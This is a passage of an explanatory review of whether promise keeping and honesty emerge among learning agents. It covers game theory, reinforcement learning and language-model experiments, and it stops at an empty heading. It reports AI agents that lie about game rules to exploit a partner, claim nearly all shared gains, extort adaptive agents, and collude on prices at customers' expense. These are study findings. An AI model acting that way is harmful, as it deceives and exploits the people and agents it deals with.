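# Can promise keeping and honesty emerge from repeated interaction among learning agents?

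## Promises, honesty and the games used to study them

Social norms are informal rules about what members of a group should and should not do. Keeping promises and telling the truth are among the most familiar, and nobody seems to have designed them. One hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) credits to Hardin's 1982 work, is that such norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members interact repeatedly. Researchers have applied the hypothesis to artificial agents: strategies in a computer simulation, programs that learn by trial and error, and language models, the systems behind chatbots.

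In the basic situation, two agents each promise to help the other, although helping reduces the helper's own reward. If both keep the promise, both gain. But each gains more by taking the other's help and withholding its own, so the likely result is that both break their promises and neither gets help. Can agents that pursue only their own reward come to keep such promises, report truthfully and refrain from exploiting one another because doing so earns them more reward? If they do, what happens to this behavior when it no longer earns them more?

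### Three norms, defined by behaviour

A promise is an announcement of one's own future action that others may rely on and that the speaker remains free to break. To measure whether agents keep promises, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used games with two stages. All agents first publicly announce their intended actions, and then each privately chooses what to do. An agent breaks its promise if its action differs from the one it announced, so the commitment-breaking rate, the share of cases in which this happens, can be measured without guessing at the agent's motives.

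An agent is honest when what it says matches what it privately knows or intends. Shi and colleagues call every mismatch between announcement and action a lie, but an agent that announces help, means it, and then changes its mind has broken a promise without lying. If it planned to withhold help when it made the announcement, it lied, even if it relents at the last moment. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter also needs a record of the agent's plan. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had their agents state a private intention before the public announcement and the final action. Honesty about facts is easier to check, because the experimenter deals the cards and can compare each agent's report with its hand.

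Non-exploitation means not using another's cooperation or weakness to take nearly all the gains of an interaction. A truthful agent can still exploit others. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide a pile of coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The agent with the winning hand values every coin at 10 and the other at 1, so they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands truthfully and let the coins go to whoever values them more. When Piche and colleagues trained each language model on its own reward, the models reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins. Pairs of these agents earned 27.5 each per round, when almost 50 was possible.

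These definitions make promises easier to measure, but they leave out that a promise is owed to a particular party, who can release the speaker from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language-model agents on this in a simulated workplace. The smaller models still kept a promise after the party it was owed to had released them from it, while larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they could. A simple count of how often actions match announcements would give the smaller models a perfect score for this behavior, even though they misunderstood the promise.

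### Norms that pay and norms that bind

An instrumental norm is a regularity of conduct that agents follow because departing from it would cost them. A deontic norm is a rule that they treat as binding even where breaking it would pay. From outside the two can look identical for years. (Philosophers disagree about promises themselves: Hobbes traced their force to fear of punishment, Hume traced promising to a human convention.)

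An experimenter can test whether people comply with a norm for its own sake or for an incentive by removing the incentive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people who comply only to earn a reward, avoid a punishment or meet others' expectations should stop once those incentives are gone. The experimenter can announce that the current round is the last, hide the players' identities, or supply a partner that cannot retaliate. Many people still cooperate in anonymous games that they know they will play only once.

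The test is good, but its results can mislead in both directions. The encyclopedia gives the example of a diner who feels the pull of the rule about leaving a 20% tip but leaves nothing. Conduct that stops when the payment stops may therefore have had a motive besides payment. Conduct that continues may be habit, or the agent may not have noticed the change. A norm can also exist when the behaviour it calls for is absent. Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik, an East African people, hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer counting shared meals would have found no norm of sharing, even though that norm was the reason they hunted alone.

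### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (help) or defect (withhold help). In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 3 for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), 2 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting therefore earns one point more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0).

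A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation would be better for both players, but each could then raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

Suppose the players can talk before they play, and both promise to cooperate. Their messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't affect payoffs and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measures the temptation to break such a promise as the best payoff an agent could get if everyone else kept their word, minus its payoff from keeping its own. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1. Breaking the promise also lowers the joint payoff from 4 to 3, so it counts in that paper's scheme as a selfish lie, as opposed to one that helps the speaker and harms nobody. Because the messages don't change the payoffs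 in the table, a player that cares only about its own payoff will defect whether or not it has promised to cooperate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk can carry information when the interests of speaker and listener are close enough, but in this game a player that plans to defect wants its partner to expect cooperation as much as an honest player does.

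Promise keeping cannot be an instrumental norm in the one-shot game, because nothing happens afterwards that could leave an agent worse off for breaking a promise. Keeping promises can benefit the agent only if something is added to the game, such as a high enough chance of further rounds, a reputation, or a penalty.

### Selection in a population

The argument so far assumes that players reason about payoffs, but evolutionary game theory does not require this. The theory goes back to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 analysis of animal contests (Han 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). In this theory, agents have fixed strategies, payoff represents biological fitness, and a strategy's success depends on how common the other strategies are.

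The standard rule of change is the replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than the average become more common. Let p be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability p and earns 2, and otherwise earns 0, so its average payoff is 2p. A defector averages 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. The average over the whole population works out at 1 + p. In the next generation the share of cooperators is its present share multiplied by the cooperators' payoff and divided by the population average:

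p′ = p × 2p / (1 + p)

If 80% of the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.6, defectors 2.6, and the population 1.8. Cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.8 × 1.6 / 1.8, or about 71%. Applying the rule again gives 59%, then 44%, 27%, 11% and, in the sixth generation, about 2%. Defectors spread because they earn more than cooperators in every generation, but the average payoff falls at each step, from 1.8 at the start to 1.02 in the sixth generation.

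The same dynamics can arise through imitation, without births or deaths. Each agent occasionally compares its last payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent did better, the first copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) cites a proof of this result by Schlag.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot invade. Formally, the common strategy must earn at least as much against itself as the alternative earns against it. If the two tie, the common strategy must also earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Defection is stable because a defector among defectors gets 1, more than the 0 a lone cooperator would get. Cooperation fails the first condition, since a lone defector among cooperators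 gets 3 while the cooperators get 2 with each other.

The replicator rule in such simulations can only change the shares of strategies that are already present, so a population made up entirely of cooperators cooperates forever, while adding a single defector is enough to start a decline in cooperation. A norm may therefore look stable only because the modeller left out the strategies that would exploit it. The results also depend on the assumption that players meet at random. When Nowak and May placed players on a grid and let them play only their neighbours, some payoffs led to universal defection within a few generations, while a smaller temptation to defect let cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely. Models like these show that a norm could arise by a given route, but whether any actual group took that route is an empirical question.

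### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning puts a similar pressure on a single agent. The agent's policy assigns each available action a probability, given what the agent observes. After each reward, the agent shifts its policy towards actions that did better than its average. If an agent cooperates half the time and its partner cooperates 80% of the time, its cooperative moves earn 1.6 on average and its defections 2.6, for an overall average of 2.1. Cooperation earns half a point less than that average and defection half a point more, so each update makes defection more likely.

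With several rounds, the agent can instead maximise the sum of present and future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight. An action's effect on the partner's next move then matters, but it is harder to account for if the partner is learning too. An independent learner ignores the partner's learning. It improves its own reward by trial and error and treats the other agents as part of its environment, even though they keep changing in response to it.

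### Language models as players, and what "emerge" means

A language model plays a game by reading a description of it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used prompts that gave the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history so far, then asked for a choice. The actions had neutral labels such as J and F in place of "cooperate" and "defect". The partner was another model or a fixed script. In a set-up like this, the points are only numbers in a text. They can influence the model's next choice because it reads the history, but they do not change the model itself unless a researcher later trains it on them.

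Saying that a norm "emerged" can mean different things. Agents may have learned the norm from reward while interacting, or selection may have spread it through a population whose members learned nothing. The agents may also have had the norm from the start, because of the human writing they were trained on and the further training that shaped their behavior. This last case is hardly emergence, but it can look the same in a transcript.

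Language models can bring a tendency to cooperate into a game before they learn anything from playing it. Affonso tested 25 models on the same games and found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size did. Training can also remove an initial tendency to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues' models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but lost that advantage when each was trained on its own reward. Whether the researchers concluded that cooperation emerges among language models might therefore have depended on whether they measured it before or after training.

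A dispute over a simpler norm shows how hard it can be to tell whether a norm emerged from interaction or came from training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues let language models meet in pairs and rewarded them for picking the same word, and whole populations settled on a shared one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might only be reproducing training data about such games. When they showed the set-up to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this knowledge could not explain the result, because the population would stay split among many words if every pair stuck to its first success.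 They added that small committed minorities could overturn a settled word, which would not happen if the models were following a memorised script.

The reply is persuasive for conventions, largely because a model cannot learn from any text which of several equally good words will win. It is less persuasive for promises, because human writing is full of advice to keep them and there is a large literature on how to play the prisoner's dilemma. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game partly to avoid this problem, and report that in informal trials of another classic, the ultimatum game, most models stated that they were drawing on published research. They also point out that models in the prisoner's dilemma behave neither like typical people nor like textbook players, so recall alone cannot fully explain how models play that game.

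One partial test is to remove the incentive to cooperate. Affonso's models knew that their game had ten rounds, and in the tenth no one could punish a defection. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, where human players typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini's cooperation looks instrumental, while Claude's may be closer to following a rule for its own sake, though Affonso allows that Claude may simply not have applied the reasoning for defecting at the end. Either way, nobody trained the model on this game, so a disposition to cooperate that outlasts the incentive is more likely to have come from its developer than from the ten rounds of play.

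## When repetition makes a promise worth keeping

A second round lets a player respond to a broken promise. Suppose two players have each promised to cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. If either player breaks the promise, the other stops cooperating for good. Whether a player does better by keeping the promise then depends on how much they would gain now by breaking it and how much they would lose later.

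### The price of a breach

Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and c the loss in each later round once the partner no longer cooperates. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of further rounds is therefore

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

(Call the sum L. Multiplying it by δ removes the first term, so L − δL = δ.) A breach costs c in each of those rounds, so keeping the promise pays as long as

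g ≤ δc / (1 − δ)

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, breaking a promise gains 3 − 2 = 1 once and then loses 2 − 1 = 1 in each later round, so δ must be at least 1/2 for the promise to be worth keeping. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives the same threshold from the payoffs as the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the payoff for mutual defection.

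At δ = 0.8 the players can expect four further rounds. A player that keeps its promise earns 2 now and 2 in each later round, or 10 in total. A player that breaks it earns 3 now and 1 in each later round, or 7. But future cooperation is worth only 4 points here, so a player does better to break a promise when the breach gains it 5 points, even if it has kept a hundred promises when a breach would have gained it 1.

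A player who makes this threat is following grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. The threat is credible because once each player expects the other to defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone. For the same reason, defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however high δ is.

### What the folk theorem adds

Full cooperation and permanent defection are only two of the possible equilibria. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the folk theorem for two players: if they are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the other can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The punishment can be temporary. In the proof, both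 players defect for a fixed number of rounds after a deviation and then return to the agreed plan.

Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose the players follow a five-round cycle in which B always cooperates, while A cooperates three times and defects twice. A averages 2.4 per round and B averages 1.2. B still does better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so with a high enough δ neither player gains by leaving the cycle. If they had announced the cycle in advance, both would be keeping their promises, and A would be taking seven-eighths of the gains from cooperation. Repetition can therefore support promise keeping even when the promises let one player exploit the other.

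When the discount factor δ is too low, the repeated game no longer has multiple equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, but many others exist when δ is exactly 1/2.

### What a promise changes when payoffs stay the same

If cooperation and defection are both equilibria, a player has to guess which one its partner will play. Let p be the probability it assigns to the partner following grim trigger, with constant defection as the only alternative. For the payoffs used here, Andres's general formula reduces to a simple condition for cooperating:

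δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p)

A player that is certain of its partner (p = 1) should cooperate only if δ is at least 1/2, as before. One that thinks the two possibilities equally likely needs a δ of at least 2/3. If δ is 0.6, the second player should defect. But if a promise raises its confidence to 90%, the threshold falls to about 0.53 and it should cooperate, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

The promise is still cheap talk, and a player that plans to defect would make it too. But in the repeated game the partner has reason to believe it, because a speaker that is believed does best by keeping its word, provided δ is high enough. In the one-shot game, that speaker would do better by defecting.

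Andres tested the idea on people, with δ set at 0.75. Participants who could communicate were more confident that their partners would cooperate, and they cooperated more. But changing the payoff for cooperating with a defector still affected how much they cooperated, so they were not fully convinced that their partners would cooperate. Boczoń and colleagues, whose experiment Andres cites, found that the benefit of communication faded once defection was the only equilibrium.

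Communication does not always increase cooperation, even when cooperation is an equilibrium. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when people could publicly commit to their actions.

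A promise also makes a breach easier to recognise. In some versions of the dilemma, players earn most by taking turns defecting. If the temptation payoff were 5 instead of 3, alternating would average 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. A defection could then be a betrayal or an agreed turn, and an announced schedule lets the partner tell which. Slow recognition makes a promise harder to sustain. If a player could break its promise twice before its partner reacted, the threshold in the original game would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71.

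### A known last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose they know that there are exactly ten. In the tenth, nobody can punish a breach, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth regardless, so a breach brings no later punishment and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, removes the future loss c from every round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that it works even if both players know only the maximum number of rounds.

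People rarely play this way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. Gemini 3 Pro likewise switched to defection in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, which fits only the first step of the argument.

One explanation is that backward induction requires each player to be certain about the other's reasoning, even after many rounds of cooperation that this reasoning rules out. A little doubt can change the result. Suppose ten rounds remain and the partner follows grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Against grim trigger, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 21, while defecting throughout earns 12. Against a constant defector, cooperating in the first round loses one point, so cooperating at the start is worthwhile once q exceeds 10%. Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982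 that a similar doubt, about whether the partner plays tit-for-tat, allows equilibria in which both players cooperate until near the end.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod ran a computer tournament to find out which strategy an agent should use against partners it knows nothing about. As *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports, fourteen invited programs played 200 rounds against one another, against copies of themselves and against a program that moved at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. It also won a second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), against entrants who had seen the first results. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: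 it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it.

Later work has weakened the case for tit-for-tat itself. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that it can never outscore the partner it is playing, so it wins only when total points decide the result. Using the scores from the first tournament, they split the programs into three groups, with a final among the group winners. Over all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and another program won 30%. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times using its surviving code. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, but it fell out of the top ten when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped.

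The advice never to defect first has held up better. The eight programs that followed it took the top eight places in Axelrod's first tournament and won 99.7% of the regrouped tournaments run by Rapoport and colleagues. But success depends on the other strategies entered. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, those trained by algorithms took most of the top places. They cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

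### Mistakes and how to repair them

Tit-for-tat does badly with flipped moves because it punishes accidental defections as if they were deliberate. Grim trigger does worse because reliable cooperation never returns after the first mistake. If two grim-trigger players each make a mistake on 1% of their moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. In the table below, one player defects by mistake in round 2 (C means cooperate and D means defect).

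| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (slip) | **D**, C | **D**, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

Although neither tit-for-tat player means to break its promise, they take turns punishing each other until another slip changes the pattern, sometimes into mutual defection. In the long run they average 1.5 points per round instead of 2, however rare the slips are.

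Generous tit-for-tat solves this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. A partner could exploit it if it forgave too often, so Molander calculated in 1985 how often it can safely forgive. With the payoffs used here, the limit is half of all defections. A partner that always defects would then earn 3 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, an average of 2, which is what it would get by cooperating. With any more forgiveness, constant defection would earn more than cooperation.

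Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 2 and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After a slip, both players defect once and then resume cooperating. This punishment is mild. With these payoffs, a deliberate breach gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in the next round, so any chance that the game ends before that round makes the breach slightly profitable.

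These two strategies became prominent through simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which players made errors and strategies spread according to their payoffs. In the 1992 simulations, players reacted only to their partner's last move, and most runs ended in constant defection. The outcome changed if the starting population included a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Defectors first wiped out the players they could exploit and then had few left to exploit, which let the reciprocators recover. A generous version of tit-for-tat then replaced the strict one.

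Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) let strategies also consider their own last move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% of the runs reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those. They did well partly because they exploit unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection against such a player, win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and attracting defectors, which helps keep cooperation stable among the other players.

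The ranking of strategies depends on whether they make mistakes. When Bruce Linster ran similar simulations in the early 1990s with strategies that made no mistakes, grim trigger usually made up more than half of the surviving population.

### Reaching the cooperative equilibrium

At δ = 0.8 the inequality holds comfortably, but an agent that keeps its promises can still do badly if few others keep theirs. In a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each over a match, and two defectors earn 5 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 7 and the tit-for-tat player earns 4. If 20% of the population plays tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat players average 5.2 and defectors 5.4, so tit-for-tat dies out under the replicator dynamics. At 30% the averages are 5.8 and 5.6, and tit-for-tat takes over. The threshold is 25%, which is also the confidence in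 one's partner that Andres's condition requires at this δ.

A population that has reached cooperation can lose it. García and Traulsen (2025) explain in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same when there are no defectors, so chance alone can make unconditional cooperators common. Defectors can then invade. Because tit-for-tat has no advantage over unconditional cooperators, it is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. García and Traulsen also found that a model with only these three strategies overstates cooperation compared with one that includes every strategy based on the partner's last move.

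Population size and the supply of new strategies matter too. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations in which new strategies kept appearing at random. With 1,000 players and a 1% mutation rate, populations reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. With 100 players, many populations stayed close to constant defection, particularly when mutations were rare. These games repeated without end, so cooperation was an equilibrium in the small populations as well. In the larger populations, mutation maintained a mix of strategies that slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation. The process worked much less well when mutations were not biased towards near-certain responses.

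## Whether reward-driven learners discover cooperative norms

Entrants to Axelrod's tournaments wrote strategies such as tit-for-tat in advance, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to find such a strategy itself. Independent learners usually end up in mutual defection, even when δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

### Why exploration favours defection

At the start of training, agents act roughly at random. If both players cooperate half the time regardless of the previous round, then with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 1 on average and defecting earns 2. Retaliation could later cancel this advantage, but a random partner doesn't retaliate. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either has learned to punish defection. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports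 this early drift towards defection in every type of learner it compared. Those that maximised only their own reward ended in full mutual defection.

A policy-gradient learner describes its policy by a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the total discounted reward that agent 1 can expect when the two agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. After each batch of games, agent 1 makes this update:

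θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁

The derivative measures how V₁ would change if θ₁ changed slightly and θ₂ stayed the same, and α sets the step size. Agent 1 estimates the derivative from the games it has played. Agent 2 does the same with V₂. Neither update accounts for how one agent's policy affects what the other learns.

A small model shows how this wears away reciprocity. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability y after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2 cooperates at a constant rate q. With these payoffs, a partner's cooperation is always worth 2 points and one's own always costs 1, so over a long game the average payoffs per round are

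V₁ = 1 + 2q − r

V₂ = 1 + 2r − q

where r = qx + (1 − q)y is agent 1's overall rate of cooperation. Agent 2 gains by cooperating more often only if x − y is greater than 1/2, that is, if agent 1 responds strongly enough to what agent 2 does. But agent 1 pays a point for each cooperative move, and its own update treats q as fixed, so it learns to reduce x. Even if the agents start with full cooperation (x = 1, y = 0 and q = 1), x eventually falls below 1/2, and agent 2 then learns to defect.

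### Early experiments, and an exception

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. All their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy. They had more difficulty against another Q-learner, because each agent's estimates went out of date as the other adapted. The agents that remembered more past rounds and explored for longer did best.

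Later experiments replaced the single choice between cooperating and defecting with sequences of actions. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Firing itself earns no reward, but two hits remove an agent from the game for a while, which lets the other collect all the apples. After 40 million steps of training, independent learners fired more often when apples were scarce or when hits removed the rival for longer. In a second game, Wolfpack, agents hunted together more often when a joint capture earned a larger reward.

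Independent learners can refrain from attacking each other, but in Gathering they did so mainly when an attack would have gained them little. When further training changed how often they fired, they almost always fired more.

Some independent learners escape mutual defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves this for Q-learners that play against copies of themselves and remember one round. The agents begin by always defecting, but they overestimate the value of cooperating. Repeated mutual defection lowers their estimate for defecting until cooperation looks better, and both try it. At first they return to defecting after each round of mutual cooperation. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, and they settle on win-stay lose-shift.

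The proof requires both agents to use the same table of estimates, so that without random exploration they change strategy together and neither exploits the other during the change. The discount factor must also exceed (temptation − reward) / (reward − payoff for mutual defection). With the payoffs used here, that ratio is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed. With a temptation of 2.5 instead of 3, it would be 1/2. If the agents learn their estimates from purely random play, always defecting is the only stable result.

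*On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) links Q-learners' cooperation to how far a game lies from the grim-trigger threshold, on the side where cooperation can be an equilibrium. This suggests that when a cooperative equilibrium only just exists, its existence is a poor guide to what agents will learn.

Bertrand and colleagues call the outcome collusion because they are interested in pricing programs. Two sellers whose programs learn to cooperate can keep prices high at their customers' expense, so a norm that benefits the agents who follow it can still harm others.

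### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the update rule and kept each agent's reward as it was. Their method, LOLA, introduced opponent shaping, which is learning that takes account of how one's actions change what the other agent learns. A LOLA agent asks how much reward it would get after its partner's next learning step, instead of treating the partner's policy as fixed. If the partner is an independent learner with step size η, that step is η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and the LOLA update becomes

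θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence the direction of that change.

Suppose all three probabilities in the small model start at 1/2. The ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both x and y, so agent 1 learns to cooperate less in either situation. At this starting point, agent 1 gains 2 points per unit increase in q. Raising x increases agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 2 per unit, while raising y reduces it by 2. LOLA's extra term is therefore 4η for x and −4η for y, which makes the gradients −0.5 + 4η and −0.5 − 4η. If η is greater than 1/8, agent 1 learns to cooperate more often after cooperation and less often after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

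Foerster and colleagues found this in their experiments. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points per round and played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. Pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02, close to the payoff for mutual defection. Both averages are three points higher than the published ones because the experiments used payoffs three points lower than those used here, a difference that doesn't change the incentives.

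In a separate comparison, two independent learners earned 1.01 each and two LOLA agents earned 1.96 each. When a LOLA agent was paired with an independent learner, the LOLA agent earned 1.72 and the independent learner 1.46. Each player would therefore do better to use LOLA, whichever method the other used. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which treated its partner as a LOLA agent, earned no more against LOLA than LOLA itself did.

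The method also worked in the Coin Game, where an agent gains a point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That figure fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate its partner's policy from the partner's moves instead of reading the policy's parameters.

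### Dropping LOLA's assumptions

LOLA depends on information that a real agent would rarely have, including its partner's learning rule. It looks only one learning step ahead, and it needs second derivatives, which are difficult to estimate from samples. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes the other isn't trying to shape anyone's learning. Later methods dropped some of these assumptions but added other requirements.

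| Method | What it no longer needs | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | The partner's learning rule; second derivatives | A partner that updates more often than the shaper; a two-level agent |
| ShapeLLM | A two-level agent | A partner that updates more often than the shaper |
| Advantage Alignment | Second derivatives; a calculation of the partner's update | Information about the partner's rewards during training |
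| Training in a mixed pool | Assumptions about the partner's learning rule; separate fast and slow learners | Varied partners during training |

In M-FOS, one agent, the shaper, observes how its partner changes over several episodes and updates itself to increase its total reward across all of them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this idea to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, puts a running count of past outcomes into the shaper's prompt. Two copies of a small Google model trained independently on a repeated prisoner's dilemma both learned to defect. When one copy was a shaper, it learned to exploit the other, so shaping does not lead to cooperation by itself. In games that rewarded coordination, the same method raised both players' payoffs.

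Advantage Alignment makes a simpler change. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. An independent learner reinforces a move according to its own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces that with

A₁ + βδ × A₂ × S

where A₂ is the move's advantage for the partner, S is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages with recent ones weighted most, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Looking only at the current round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If βδ is 0.5 and things have been going well (S = 2), the total is +0.5 and the agent learns to cooperate more. If things have been going badly (S = −2), the total is −1.5 and it learns to cooperate less. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*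 (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds up the extra term over all the other agents.

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train language models on Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game in which agents trained only on their own reward had claimed everything. Pairs trained with the new method averaged 41.6 per agent, compared with 27.5 for greedy pairs. When an agent trained with the new method played a greedy one, it earned 26.2 and the greedy agent earned 30.0, so it lost little by being willing to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and an attempt to train a different family of models failed when their outputs became malformed.

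Piche and colleagues also trained new agents, each on its own reward, against partners that no longer learned. The new agents learned to cooperate with a retaliatory partner trained with Advantage Alignment. But against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which could be misled, they learned to take more than their share, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without any special shaping rule. Their agents used sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against partners with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Nobody told the learner which kind of partner it faced, so it had to infer the partner's strategy from its moves and adapt within the game.

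This ability to adapt also made the agents exploitable. In a separate test, a new agent learned to extort an adaptive one, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training reinforced the change.

The learners returned to mutual defection when the researchers either removed the fixed-strategy partners or told each learner who its partner was. In the second case, the learners no longer needed to infer their partners' strategies during play. Self-interested learning therefore produced cooperation in this experiment, but only with a training pool that the researchers had designed to make agents adaptable.

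### Cooperation written into the reward

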